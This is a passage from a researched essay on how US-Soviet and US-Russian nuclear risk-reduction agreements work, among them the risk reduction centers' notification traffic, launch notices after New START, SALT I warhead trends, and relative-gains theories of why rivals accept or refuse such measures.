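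No senior official has to approve a notice like this, because the governments in effect approved all the later messages when they negotiated the agreement and decided what to report, when and in what form. The coded hotline messages of 1976 were also written in advance, but a duty officer could not send one until the president had agreed to it.

Routine notices are also easier to interpret than hotline messages, whose arrival was significant in itself. Launch notices all look alike, so nobody has to wonder what the other president meant by one. Sending them regularly also makes a missing notice easier to spot. If the Russian center normally announces its tests and a missile appears without warning, American officers have good reason to ask about it.

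The disadvantage is that routine messages cover only the events that negotiators anticipated. For anything else, someone with authority still has to decide quickly whether to send a message.

### What the message counts measure

By the end of 1988 the centers had exchanged about 1,800 treaty messages. The State Department reports that almost all of them concerned the INF Treaty.

The next figure officials usually give is 15,000 notifications in support of nearly 20 agreements, but sources disagree about the period it covers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote an official who used it on the center's tenth anniversary, in 1998, which suggests a running total. FAS's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers [NRRC]* gives it as the number for 1997 alone. The FAS reading is more plausible. A total of 15,000 over ten years would mean about 1,500 a year, fewer than in the first nine months, even though the centers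 later took on many more agreements.

Much of that growth had little to do with the Soviet Union or Russia. In 1991 the American center became a hub for a European security network, and it later carried notices about tanks, observation flights and chemical weapons. In 2013 the United States and Russia began using the centers for notices about computer security. By 2023 the American center was serving 13 agreements and had more than 50 foreign partners besides Russia.

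The busiest agreement between Washington and Moscow in recent years was New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It required notices of missile launches, bomber flights and inspections, and of weapons that either side had built or scrapped. The two centers exchanged more than 25,000 of them over the treaty's life, according to Connecticut Public (2026). The director of the American center gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov these annual figures:

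| Year | Sent by the United States | Received from Russia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,172 | 1,035 | 2,207 |
| 2018 | 1,479 | 941 | 2,420 |
| 2019 | 1,514 | 854 | 2,368 |
| 2020 | 1,295 | 825 | 2,120 |
| 2021 | 1,027 | 677 | 1,704 |
| 2022 | 1,182 | 891 | 2,073 |

Gottemoeller led the American negotiators of New START, but she and Zhukov concede that these numbers do not show that the centers have reduced the risk of war. In the table, traffic rose by about a fifth between 2021 and 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and few people would conclude that nuclear war became less likely that year. The rush of messages in 1988 came from a treaty that required a lot of paperwork.

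How much risk a notice removes depends on how likely the event was to alarm the other side without it, whether the notice reaches the people who would be alarmed, and whether they believe it. A bomber flying from one American base to another would probably worry nobody in Moscow, so announcing the flight prevents very little. An unannounced missile launch from the sea would be far more alarming, so one notice of such a launch could be worth more than a thousand about bombers.

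Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the routine traffic is still useful because it makes the channel predictable and keeps it reliable for when an important message comes. They suggest measuring how quickly a message is translated and reaches the agencies that need it. That would be a good test of the centers, but it would not measure how the readers react.

The absence of a nuclear war can't settle the matter either, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, including in the four decades before the centers existed. Gottemoeller and Zhukov therefore turn to two incidents.

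### The alert of 2001 and the rocket of 1995

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. (The State Department's history mistakenly calls this the highest level.) Russian officers could have mistaken the alert for preparation to attack Russia. The military's link to Moscow, in the damaged Pentagon, was down, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the American center send a message. The message gave the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia".

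In 2001 the United States explained its alert to Moscow without Moscow having to ask. Nixon had not used the hotline to explain the alert of October 1973, which was at the same level.

Even so, the message may not have changed much. Relations were fairly good in 2001, and the attacks had been on television around the world, so Russian officers had an obvious explanation for the alert. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help, but that does not show he would have been alarmed without the message. The incident is better evidence that the line was staffed and working on a day when another link had failed. Because the message was a one-off that a senior official had to order, we can learn little from it about the value of routine notices.

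The other incident took place in January 1995, when Russia's early warning system detected a Norwegian research rocket, a Black Brant XII. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry about the launch in advance through an established procedure, but for reasons that are still unknown, the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence or the crews watching the warning system. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. He and his top commanders then spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases from which they could order a nuclear launch.

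The two centers had been working for almost seven years by then, but they had no part in the scare. The 1988 agreement binds only the United States and Russia and covers only long-range ballistic missiles, so it did not apply to a Norwegian research rocket. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it "fair to assume" that the notice would have reached the right people, and averted the scare, if Norway and Russia had arranged to send it through the Russian NRRC.

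The notice got lost somewhere between the Foreign Ministry and the Ministry of Defence. The Russian center is in the Ministry of Defence, so sending the notice there would have removed the step that failed. The center's staff also handled launch notices regularly and would have recognized one, whereas a Foreign Ministry clerk might have taken it for a courtesy message about scientific research.

But the center would still have had to pass the notice to the warning crews, and nobody outside the Russian government knows how well that step worked in 1995. The cause of the original failure is also unknown, so sending the notice to a different office might not have prevented it. If an official neglected to forward a letter, an official at the center could have done the same. The arrangement would probably have made the scare much less likely, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov make a stronger claim than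 that.

Norway gave notice in good time, as it was supposed to, and the receiving government lost the message. An agreement on notifications can specify the format and the deadline, but the sender cannot check that the message has reached the radar operator.

### What still flows after Ukraine and New START

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended most other official contact about nuclear weapons, but the centers kept working. The United States broke off talks on strategic stability after three meetings under President Joe Biden (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). When Putin announced a "special duty regime" for his nuclear forces, the United States postponed a missile test and did not change its own alert level, and both countries kept sending New START notices through the centers.

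The narrowness of the 1987 agreement may have helped keep the message link open. The talks that Washington suspended were the kind of discussion of doctrine that Nunn and Warner had wanted the centers to host. If the centers had hosted them, the United States would have found it harder to suspend the talks without affecting the link.

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defence. The United States kept sending its own notices until June, hoping to draw Russia back. Both governments said they would still announce missile launches under the 1988 agreement. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said technicians were still testing the communication channels, and the director of the American center confirmed that test messages were going out several times a day.

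New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally answered Putin's offer to respect the treaty's main limits for another year. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that his country would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. That promise covers the number of weapons and does not bring back the notices about them.

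The best recent evidence on launch notices comes from a dispute about China. On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine test-fired a missile into the Pacific. Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* reported that in August the United States and 40 other countries called on all relevant states to give at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. The Russian Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal as legally baseless but said it could not be aimed at Russia because Moscow already sends such notices to Washington on a reciprocal basis, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026).

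A ministry's claim about its own conduct is usually weak evidence, but Washington could easily have contradicted this one if it were false. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, a commentary on the appeal from nonproliferation.eu, also describes both countries as fulfilling the 1988 agreement. It adds that they do so alongside the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 arrangement under which 145 countries share information about missile and space launches.

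| Notices between the United States and Russia | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launches of long-range missiles, under the 1988 agreement | Both still send them |
| Missile and space launches, under the Hague Code | Both still take part |
| Weapons, bomber movements and inspections, under New START | Stopped in 2023; treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, under the INF Treaty | Ended in 2019 |
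| Underground nuclear tests, under two older treaties | Eight a year each way up to 2022; no later public figures |
| Major exercises with heavy bombers, under a 1989 agreement | No recent public confirmation |
| Tests of the line itself | Several a day in 2023; no later public report |

The centers no longer exchange most of the messages they once did, but they still send the notices most likely to prevent a false alarm. Each government would notice if the other's announcements stopped, and both face a similar danger if a warning crew mistakes a test for an attack. New START's notices instead helped each side check that the other was obeying the treaty's limits, and Russia could withhold them to pressure Washington without making its own missile tests more dangerous.

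Attempts to extend launch notices to other nuclear powers have made little progress. The United States proposed an arrangement among the five recognized nuclear powers, but *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (2026), reports that the five have not reached consensus. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, announced after a meeting in Shenzhen that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps for managing those risks.

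## The arms race that continued alongside the agreements

When the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline in 1963, they together had about 4,200 nuclear warheads on missiles and bombers that could reach each other's territory. By the end of 1987, the year they agreed on the risk reduction centers, they had about 23,400. The four agreements may have helped lead to limits on these weapons, had no effect on them, or made it easier to keep building them.

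### Warheads and launchers from 1963 to 1987

Norris, Arkin and Cochran estimated American and Soviet strategic forces year by year in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1987*, a working paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Strategic weapons are built to strike the other superpower's homeland from long range. The table counts each bomber, land-based missile launcher and submarine missile tube as a launcher.

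| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1,812 | 3,612 | 302 | 589 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,601 | 2,207 | 2,573 |
| 1987 | 2,001 | 13,002 | 2,535 | 10,442 |

The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so the Soviet figures are rough. They are still fairly close to those in Norris and Cochran's 1997 revision, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, which puts the Soviet warhead totals for the same years at 608, 2,550 and 10,620. The American figures are open to dispute too. The Defense Department counted only 5,700 American warheads in mid-1972, partly because it counted fewer weapons per bomber, but its count still doubled between 1967 and 1981.

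The total American stockpile, including short-range weapons, fell from 28,133 warheads in 1963 to 26,516 in 1972 and 23,575 in 1987, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Its total explosive power fell faster, from 15,977 megatons in 1963 to 4,882 in 1987. The United States was replacing very large bombs with smaller warheads and retiring short-range weapons, while increasing the number of warheads it could fire at the Soviet Union.

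The Soviet Union was adding weapons of every range. CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* estimates that its total stockpile grew from about 4,200 in 1963 to 14,500 in 1972, and Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* estimates that it reached about 38,600 in 1985. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) calculates that the world total peaked at more than 70,000 in 1986.

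### What each side was building when it signed

The US Air Force began putting Titan II missiles into service on June 8, 1963, twelve days before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline memorandum. Each missile carried a nine-megaton warhead. The number of American land-based missiles nearly tripled that year, from 203 to 597.

By the time of the Accidents Measures Agreement in 1971, the United States had stopped adding missiles and was putting more warheads on the ones it had. It did this with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile send warheads to several targets. American submarines had 656 missile tubes in both 1970 and 1979, but their warheads increased from 656 to 5,088. The Soviet Union was still adding launchers, and FAS's *SALT 1* puts the rate at about 200 land-based missiles a year.

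The signing of INCSEA in 1972 coincided with a change in Soviet naval thinking. The historian Mary Glantz, in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command collection, counted articles in the Soviet General Staff's restricted journal. She found 37 on naval subjects in the eight or so years from 1972, compared with 33 in the previous fourteen. She concluded that Soviet planners, who thought Vietnam had weakened the United States, had decided to build a surface fleet that could challenge the US Navy around the world. Articles are only indirect evidence of what shipyards were doing, but American admirals were already alarmed. In March 1971 Admiral Zumwalt told a Senate committee that the US Navy would lose a conventional war against the Soviet one, and in the 1980s Congress paid for a fleet of almost 600 ships. (A journalist, Gregory Vistica, later accused Navy leaders of having known that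 the Soviet fleet was a "paper tiger".)

When the two governments agreed on the risk reduction centers in September 1987, the United States was deploying the MX, a missile with up to ten warheads. It was also researching missile defences under President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. Three months later the Soviet Union deployed its first SS-24 missiles, which it carried on railway cars.

### What SALT I limited

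On May 26, 1972, the day after the two navies' representatives signed INCSEA, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The treaty allowed each country 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

The Interim Agreement (text reprinted by NTI, an American nonprofit) barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972, and from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. Each country could keep the submarine launchers it already had or was building. It could add more, up to an agreed ceiling, only if it scrapped an older launcher for each new one. The Soviet Union appears to have made such replacements. Between 1975 and 1978,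 its land-based launchers fell from 1,587 to 1,398, while its submarine launchers rose from 771 to 1,002.

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads. Between 1972 and 1987, the number of American and Soviet missile launchers increased by only about 7 percent, from 3,760 to 4,020, but the number of warheads on those missiles nearly tripled, from about 6,000 to 17,500. Launchers were easier to limit because satellite images showed silos but not how many warheads were inside each missile. Even in 1987, according to Norris and colleagues, American intelligence was unsure how many warheads Soviet missiles carried.

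The negotiators knew the limits were modest. The official history reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the Interim Agreement a "holding action" to allow time for more talks. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed in principle in 1974 on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. That was close to what each country already had, and the two countries needed another five years to turn the agreement into a treaty.

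The spread of MIRVs probably made the problem of accidental war worse. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys half the enemy's missiles and has none left. If each missile has ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Striking first then gives a much larger advantage, so a government that sees an ambiguous warning has more reason to fire before it loses its missiles.

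The move to submarines had the opposite effect, because an enemy can rarely find them. Submarines carried about 4 percent of American strategic warheads in 1963 and 43 percent in 1987. But the Soviet Union had more than 60 percent of its warheads on land-based missiles in 1987, and it kept only 15 to 20 percent of its missile submarines at sea. Soviet leaders therefore had stronger reasons than American leaders to launch on warning, and they would have benefited most from a quick and believable explanation of a false alarm.

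### Whether the agreements affected the build-up

Kennedy had hoped the hotline would lead to broader measures, and the dates of later agreements suggest he was right. A treaty banning most nuclear tests came less than two months after the hotline agreement. SALT I came eight months after the Accidents Measures Agreement, and the INF Treaty came three months after the agreement on the risk reduction centers.

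However, the talks on weapons usually began first. SALT had been under way for almost two years when it produced the Accidents Measures Agreement as a by-product, and negotiations on intermediate-range missiles had started in 1981. The accident agreements were quicker to finish, so they appeared earlier, but that does not mean they made the weapons agreements possible. If they helped reduce strategic warheads, they did so slowly. By the revised estimates, Soviet strategic warheads peaked in 1989, 26 years after the hotline, and the deep cuts came as the Cold War was ending. At most, the early agreements gave diplomats some practice and showed that a signed deal with the other side could last.

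The warhead counts fit better with the view that the agreements had little to do with the arms race. If the agreements had restrained it, growth should have slowed in both countries after 1972, when three of the four were in force. Growth slowed only in the United States, from about 440 strategic warheads a year between 1963 and 1972 to about 360 a year between 1972 and 1987. Over the same periods, Soviet growth rose from about 220 a year to about 525. These figures cannot isolate the effect of accident prevention, because SALT I took effect in the same year as INCSEA.

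The arms build-up created some of the dangers that the agreements addressed. If the Soviet navy had stayed near home, it would have had far fewer close encounters with American ships.

More troublingly, the agreements may have made the arms race safer and therefore easier to continue. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, the strategist Colin Gray (1989) reported two related complaints about arms control. Some critics thought it had a "lulling" effect that led Western democracies to neglect their defences. Others complained that it gave governments a respectable reason to modernize their weapons. Only the second effect, which would raise military spending rather than lower it, would help an arms race continue.

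The dates give little support to the idea that accident-prevention agreements helped the build-up continue. The first Minuteman III missiles, the American land-based missiles with MIRVs, went on alert in August 1970, more than a year before the Accidents Measures Agreement. The Titan II was in service before the hotline. Admirals justified their requests for a bigger fleet by saying that the Soviet navy was winning, not that INCSEA had made it safer to sail near Soviet ships. The agreements may still have calmed voters who would otherwise have demanded an end to the build-up, but testing this would require evidence on public opinion.

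### Safer encounters, and more of them

Even if the agreements did not encourage either side to build more weapons, they could have encouraged commanders to take more risks with the ones they had. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers with better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the safety they gained.

Suppose two navies meet at close quarters 100 times a year, and each encounter has a 0.1 percent chance of serious escalation (the numbers are invented). The expected number of escalations is 0.1 a year (100 × 0.001). If an agreement halves the risk of each encounter to 0.05 percent, but captains feel safer and meet 200 times a year, the expected number is still 0.1 (200 × 0.0005). The navies are watching and following each other twice as much, and the agreement has not made war any less likely.

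If encounters had risen only to 150, the expected number would have fallen to 0.075, a quarter lower than before. To cancel the benefit completely, encounters have to multiply by the same factor that the risk per encounter is divided by. If an agreement cut that risk by 60 percent, there would have to be two and a half times as many encounters to leave the total unchanged.

Risk compensation has occurred only if the agreement itself caused the extra encounters. Suppose both fleets were growing anyway and would have met 200 times a year with or without an agreement. The expected number of escalations would have risen to 0.2 without the agreement, but stays at 0.1 with it. An observer comparing the two years would see no improvement, even though the agreement had halved the danger.

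There is little evidence that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) led American and Soviet captains to take more risks. No public record shows how often their ships met before and after the agreement. Meetings probably became more frequent because the Soviet navy was operating more widely, but that expansion had begun in the mid-1960s, well before INCSEA. The surviving accounts also point to fewer dangerous incidents after 1972, which would be surprising if captains had taken enough extra risk to cancel out the added safety. The worst later clashes, in the Black Sea, arose from a legal dispute over territorial waters, and nobody involved seems to have relied on INCSEA to keep them safe.

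Norris and Cochran estimate that the United States had about 7,250 strategic weapons on alert at the end of 1989, over 2,100 more than in 1981. The number on alert is one measure of nuclear risk-taking, because having more weapons ready to fire creates more chances for an accident or an unauthorized launch. But much of the increase came from new cruise missiles on Air Force bombers, and nothing in the record suggests that planners approved them because Washington had promised to report accidents to Moscow.

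Political leaders could also have compensated by pushing harder in crises that seemed safer, as Jervis expected. Nixon's alert in October 1973 is a poor example because he didn't explain it. Risk compensation therefore remains a reasonable worry with little direct support, and the evidence from the sea suggests that it doesn't cancel the agreements' whole benefit.

### Judging the risk of a war that never happened

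The absence of an inadvertent nuclear war after 1963 proves little about the agreements, because there had been none before 1963 either. Even a large reduction in risk would be hard to detect from the absence of war alone. Suppose the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war was 2 percent a year without the agreements and 1 percent with them (again, both numbers are invented). Over the 28 years from the hotline to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, the chance of no such war would be 0.99²⁸, or about 75 percent, if the agreements worked, and 0.98²⁸, or about 57 percent, if they did nothing. Peace is the more likely outcome in both cases, so observing it should make us only slightly more confident that the agreements halved the risk.

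The effect of the agreements is also hard to isolate, because there is no Cold War without a hotline to compare with the real one and too much else changed at the same time. Submarine missiles made it safer to wait before launching, while MIRVs made it more dangerous. Relations between the two governments improved in the early 1970s, when they signed two of the agreements, and again in 1987, when they signed another. Gray pointed out that better relations make agreements both possible and less important. If two governments sign a deal because they have become less hostile, the reduced hostility may explain any later calm.

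Gray considered arms control "modestly unhelpful", but he conceded that both its critics and its moderate supporters had problems with their evidence. He thought past agreements might have had little visible effect more because of the superpowers' political ambitions and the size of their arsenals than because of arms control itself.

His point about relations is easier to answer for INCSEA than for the other agreements, because incidents apparently stayed well below 1960s levels even when relations were bad in the early 1980s. The navies' years of experience in handling each other may also have kept incidents down, but this period still helps distinguish the agreement's effect from that of détente better than anything in the history of the hotline does.

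It is easier to show that the agreements reduced misreadings than that they prevented a war. Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, the rules for ships at sea and the launch notices each removed some chances for one side to misread the other. The agreements therefore plausibly lowered the risk of inadvertent war, provided that neither side took on enough new risk to offset the reduction. How much they lowered it depends on how often a misreading would otherwise have led to a nuclear attack, which can't be estimated because no misreading has ever led to one.

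## Why the rivals accepted these measures and refused others

The United States and the Soviet Union rejected many measures that might have made an accidental war less likely. The 1958 conference on surprise attack ended without an agreement, the US Navy refused to accept fixed distances between ships, and Soviet negotiators kept notices of military exercises out of the risk reduction centers. A well-known explanation is that governments care how much they gain relative to their rivals, so the superpowers signed the measures that helped both about equally and refused those that would have helped one side more.

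### Grieco's formula

The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this explanation into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state may refuse a deal that helps its partner more than itself, even when it is certain the partner will keep its promise. He thought scholars known as institutionalists had misunderstood the problem when they argued that rivals can often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again and can punish cheating next time.

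In Grieco's formula, the value of a deal to a state is:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, and it should be much higher between enemies. The state accepts the deal if U is positive.

The table applies the formula to three deals, using invented numbers. In the first, both sides gain the same amount of safety. In the second, the rival gains slightly more safety. In the third, the state's safety help also gives its rival a military capability worth 0.3.

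| Deal | Own gain (V) | Rival's gain (W) | Value (U) | Deal fails when k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal safety | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |
| Slightly more safety for the rival | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.1k | 5 |
| Safety plus a capability for the rival | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.3k | About 1.7 |

When the gains are equal, the gap is zero, so k has no effect. The first deal is worth 0.5 even to a government that cares intensely about its rival's progress. The third deal fails at a fairly low k, although it makes both countries safer.

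In general, a deal that favours the rival fails once k exceeds V ÷ (W − V). A greater shared danger raises this threshold because it increases both sides' gains from safety without widening the gap between them. If removing the danger were worth 5 to each side instead of 0.5, the third deal would not fail until k reached about 17. Under this formula, a large enough shared danger can therefore outweigh a rival's advantage.

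Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that the formula allows cooperation that Grieco's own description of it rules out. Grieco wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement if its partners gain more. But if a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25), or 0.5. Because U is positive, the state should accept.

Lieshout's more important criticism was that Grieco ignored what happens if there is no deal. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it, and a state that is better off without a deal will refuse one even if it would gain more than its partner. V therefore makes sense only if it measures how much an agreement improves on the state's prospects without one, and those prospects were frightening after October 1962.

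### When a rival's gain is a threat

Nobody can measure k directly, so an analyst can always say that a government that refused a deal must have had a high k, without explaining the refusal. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on a political scientist's website, follows Robert Powell in objecting that the debate treats a state's concern about relative gains as a cause, when it is an effect of how dangerous the state's surroundings are and needs explaining itself.

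Powell (1991) had offered such an explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. In his model, a state worries about its rival's gain if the rival could use it to attack without suffering unacceptable losses. If war would be so destructive that neither side would choose it, the rival's extra gain does little harm and cooperation becomes easier. The optimists and the pessimists could therefore both be right in different circumstances.

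Nuclear weapons made war between the superpowers extremely destructive. By Powell's reasoning, they should therefore have cared fairly little about who gained more from most deals. The exceptions would be gains that made a first strike more tempting, such as a better way to find the other side's submarines. Analysts can look for such gains in advance to predict when k, the weight a state puts on relative gains, will be high, instead of inferring it from a refusal.

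In another reply, Duncan Snidal found that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose one state gains 0.5 from a deal and its rival gains 0.8. If they are the only two states, the first falls behind by 0.3. If there are eight others that gain nothing, it falls 0.3 behind its rival but moves 0.5 ahead of each of the other eight, so its position improves on average.

Snidal's result is of little use for explaining the Cold War, because the two superpowers were so much stronger than everyone else that each mainly compared itself with the other. Grieco also disputed the result in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, a published exchange among the three. He objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model more constructive but thought it left out other reasons to care about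 a rival's gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco had criticized.

James Fearon offered a different explanation for failed deals in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) and applied it to the early Cold War arms competition. Before states can enforce an agreement, they have to settle its terms, and each may hold out for better ones. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more its terms matter and the longer each state has reason to hold out.

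For example, suppose one version of an agreement gives a government benefits worth 6 a year and another gives it 4. If the agreement will end a year from now, whenever the governments sign it, the government gains by holding out for the better version only if its rival gives way within four months. If the agreement will end in twenty years, the government gains even if the rival takes six years to give way. This is true even for a government that does not care about its rival's gain. Fearon's argument also suggests that an agreement should be easier to reach if governments can leave or revise it later, since a bad clause then does them less harm.

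### What the four agreements had in common

Under these theories, the four agreements were easy cases. Each gave the two sides similar benefits. The hotline let either leader write to the other, and the rules against mock attacks protected both navies. Neither government could use a notice about a missile test to build a better missile.

The agreements also revealed few secrets. Leaders chose what to write on the hotline, and each government decided for itself whether an accident was serious enough to report under the 1971 agreement. The rules for ships at sea covered behaviour that both crews could see. A launch notice announced an event that the other side's radars would have detected anyway.

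The generals and admirals had little to lose because the agreements did not limit weapons. The leased cable, teleprinters and two small offices the agreements required also cost almost nothing compared with the missile programs they were meant to make safer.

The agreements were also easy to leave. Either government could withdraw from INCSEA on six months' notice and from the agreement on the risk reduction centers on twelve months' notice. A leader who had lost interest in the hotline could stop using it. The Soviet delegation accepted INCSEA without fixed distances on the understanding that it could raise them again later, as Fearon's argument would predict.

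Each government also ran its own equipment and offices on its own territory, so neither had to let the other's agencies operate there. The two countries' attempt to share a building showed that this was more than a minor convenience.

The two sides benefited equally partly because negotiators removed provisions that would have benefited one side more. The Americans kept fixed distances and rules for hunting submarines out of INCSEA, and negotiators narrowed the 1987 agreement on the risk reduction centers in a similar way. Because the finished texts contain only what survived the bargaining, we cannot conclude from them that accident prevention naturally benefits rivals equally.

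It would be circular to call an agreement's benefits equal because both governments signed it, since the theory could then never be wrong. For the hotline, the annex provides separate evidence because it divides the costs so carefully. For INCSEA, the separate evidence is that American officials had recorded their worries about intelligence before the second round of talks. The evidence is weaker for the 1971 agreement, whose most sensitive duties were worded so loosely that neither side risked much by accepting them.

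### Soviet proposals for the oceans

The refused measures are a harder test. They include a long series of Soviet proposals, beginning in 1986, to restrict what navies could do and where they could go. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy, 1991), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon, describes them in detail. Some would have required notice of naval exercises or banned American and Soviet naval operations in major shipping lanes. Others would have kept warships a set distance from the other side's coast or closed foreign naval bases.

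In March 1989, Soviet diplomats proposed a smaller package of measures at a 35-nation conference in Vienna. They wanted countries to give notice of large naval exercises, allow others to observe them, and limit their size, frequency and length. The package would have banned exercises in busy shipping and fishing areas and in important straits. It also included a multilateral agreement to prevent incidents in the seas and airspace around Europe.

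Like the four agreements, most of these proposals did not limit the number of ships or weapons, but Washington still rejected them. The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that the navies' needs were "inherently asymmetrical". The United States had to cross two oceans to reach its allies, while the Soviet Union could reach much of Europe and Asia by land. A rule that kept both navies out of the same waters would therefore have restricted the Americans much more.

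Soviet officers also made a relative-gains argument. A member of the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO was ahead in strike aircraft and naval forces, and that it was unfair to remove only the imbalances that favoured the East. The Americans considered each naval proposal by itself, while the Soviets considered the whole military balance and thought they had already made most of the concessions.

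The most revealing proposal was to set aside areas of sea where neither side could hunt submarines. They would have sheltered Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles, leaving Moscow less tempted to fire on an ambiguous warning. The United States would have benefited from that, but it would also have given up a way of threatening Soviet forces. Powell's reasoning suggests this is the kind of loss a government should mind most.

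This looks like a case in which Washington rejected a measure that would have made both countries safer because the Soviet Union would have gained more from it. The evidence is not conclusive. Lacy suspected that nobody in Moscow had thought the idea through, and a badly designed sanctuary might not have made anyone safer. Washington also broadly rejected the Soviet proposals, so its objections to the whole package may have mattered more than what it thought of submarine sanctuaries.

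Lacy gave several other reasons for the refusals. He thought that exchanging information and giving notice of exercises might be harmless or even slightly useful to the United States, but that accepting them could lead to demands for tighter limits. The Soviets had made so many proposals that American officials could not tell what Moscow really wanted or where it would stop. The US Navy opposed even minor naval arms control, and by 1990 the collapse of the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had left Washington with little reason to bargain.

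Fear of further demands would explain why the Americans turned down even the mild parts of the Vienna package, including an incidents agreement much like the one they had proposed to Moscow in 1968. The package also counts against Schelling's expectation that the biases in a large package would cancel out. Almost every item restricted the Americans, who depended more on the sea, so adding items made the package worse for them.

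Lacy suggested that cutting forces might work better than restricting their movements. The Soviet Union had between 260 and 280 attack submarines, and the United States had 92. If both came down to 50 or 60, the Soviets would scrap at least four for every American one, but they would also face far fewer American submarines near their own missile-carrying ones and save a lot of money. An unequal cut may therefore balance the two sides' gains better than a rule that applies identically to both. Soviet officials whom Lacy interviewed in 1990 showed no sign of wanting such a deal.

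### The warning center that never opened

The Joint Data Exchange Center had most of the features that had helped the four agreements succeed, but it still failed. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced the idea in September 1998. On June 4, 2000, Clinton and Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, signed the agreement to build it. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) reproduces the text, whose stated aim was to limit the consequences of a false warning of missile attack.

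Under the plan, Americans and Russians would have worked side by side at a center in Moscow. According to FAS's *Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC)*, the center would have exchanged information from both countries' warning systems about launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. It would also have stored the notices each side sent before a launch. A Russian officer puzzled by a radar track could have compared it with what American sensors had detected, which would have been more convincing than an American denial.

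The agreement did not limit any weapons, and both governments could leave it easily. Article 19 of the White House text set a term of ten years and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. But the agreement involved more sensitive information than the older ones, because data from warning systems can show how well those systems work.

The publicly stated obstacles, taxes and liability, were much more ordinary. In 2001 Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar in Washington that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction. Fox News reported that he hoped the center could open for testing at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these points within two months. Seven years later, lawyers were still discussing liability at the Russian Foreign Ministry. The State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia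 Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a cable about the talks, described the failure to resolve liability and taxation as an impediment since 2000. The agreement's first ten-year term ran out in 2010 with the center still not open.

Relative gains explain this failure poorly. Russia's warning network had deteriorated after the Soviet Union broke up, so Russia probably stood to gain more from shared data than the United States. If relative gains were the main concern, we would expect the United States to hesitate, but the reported obstacles were Russian demands.

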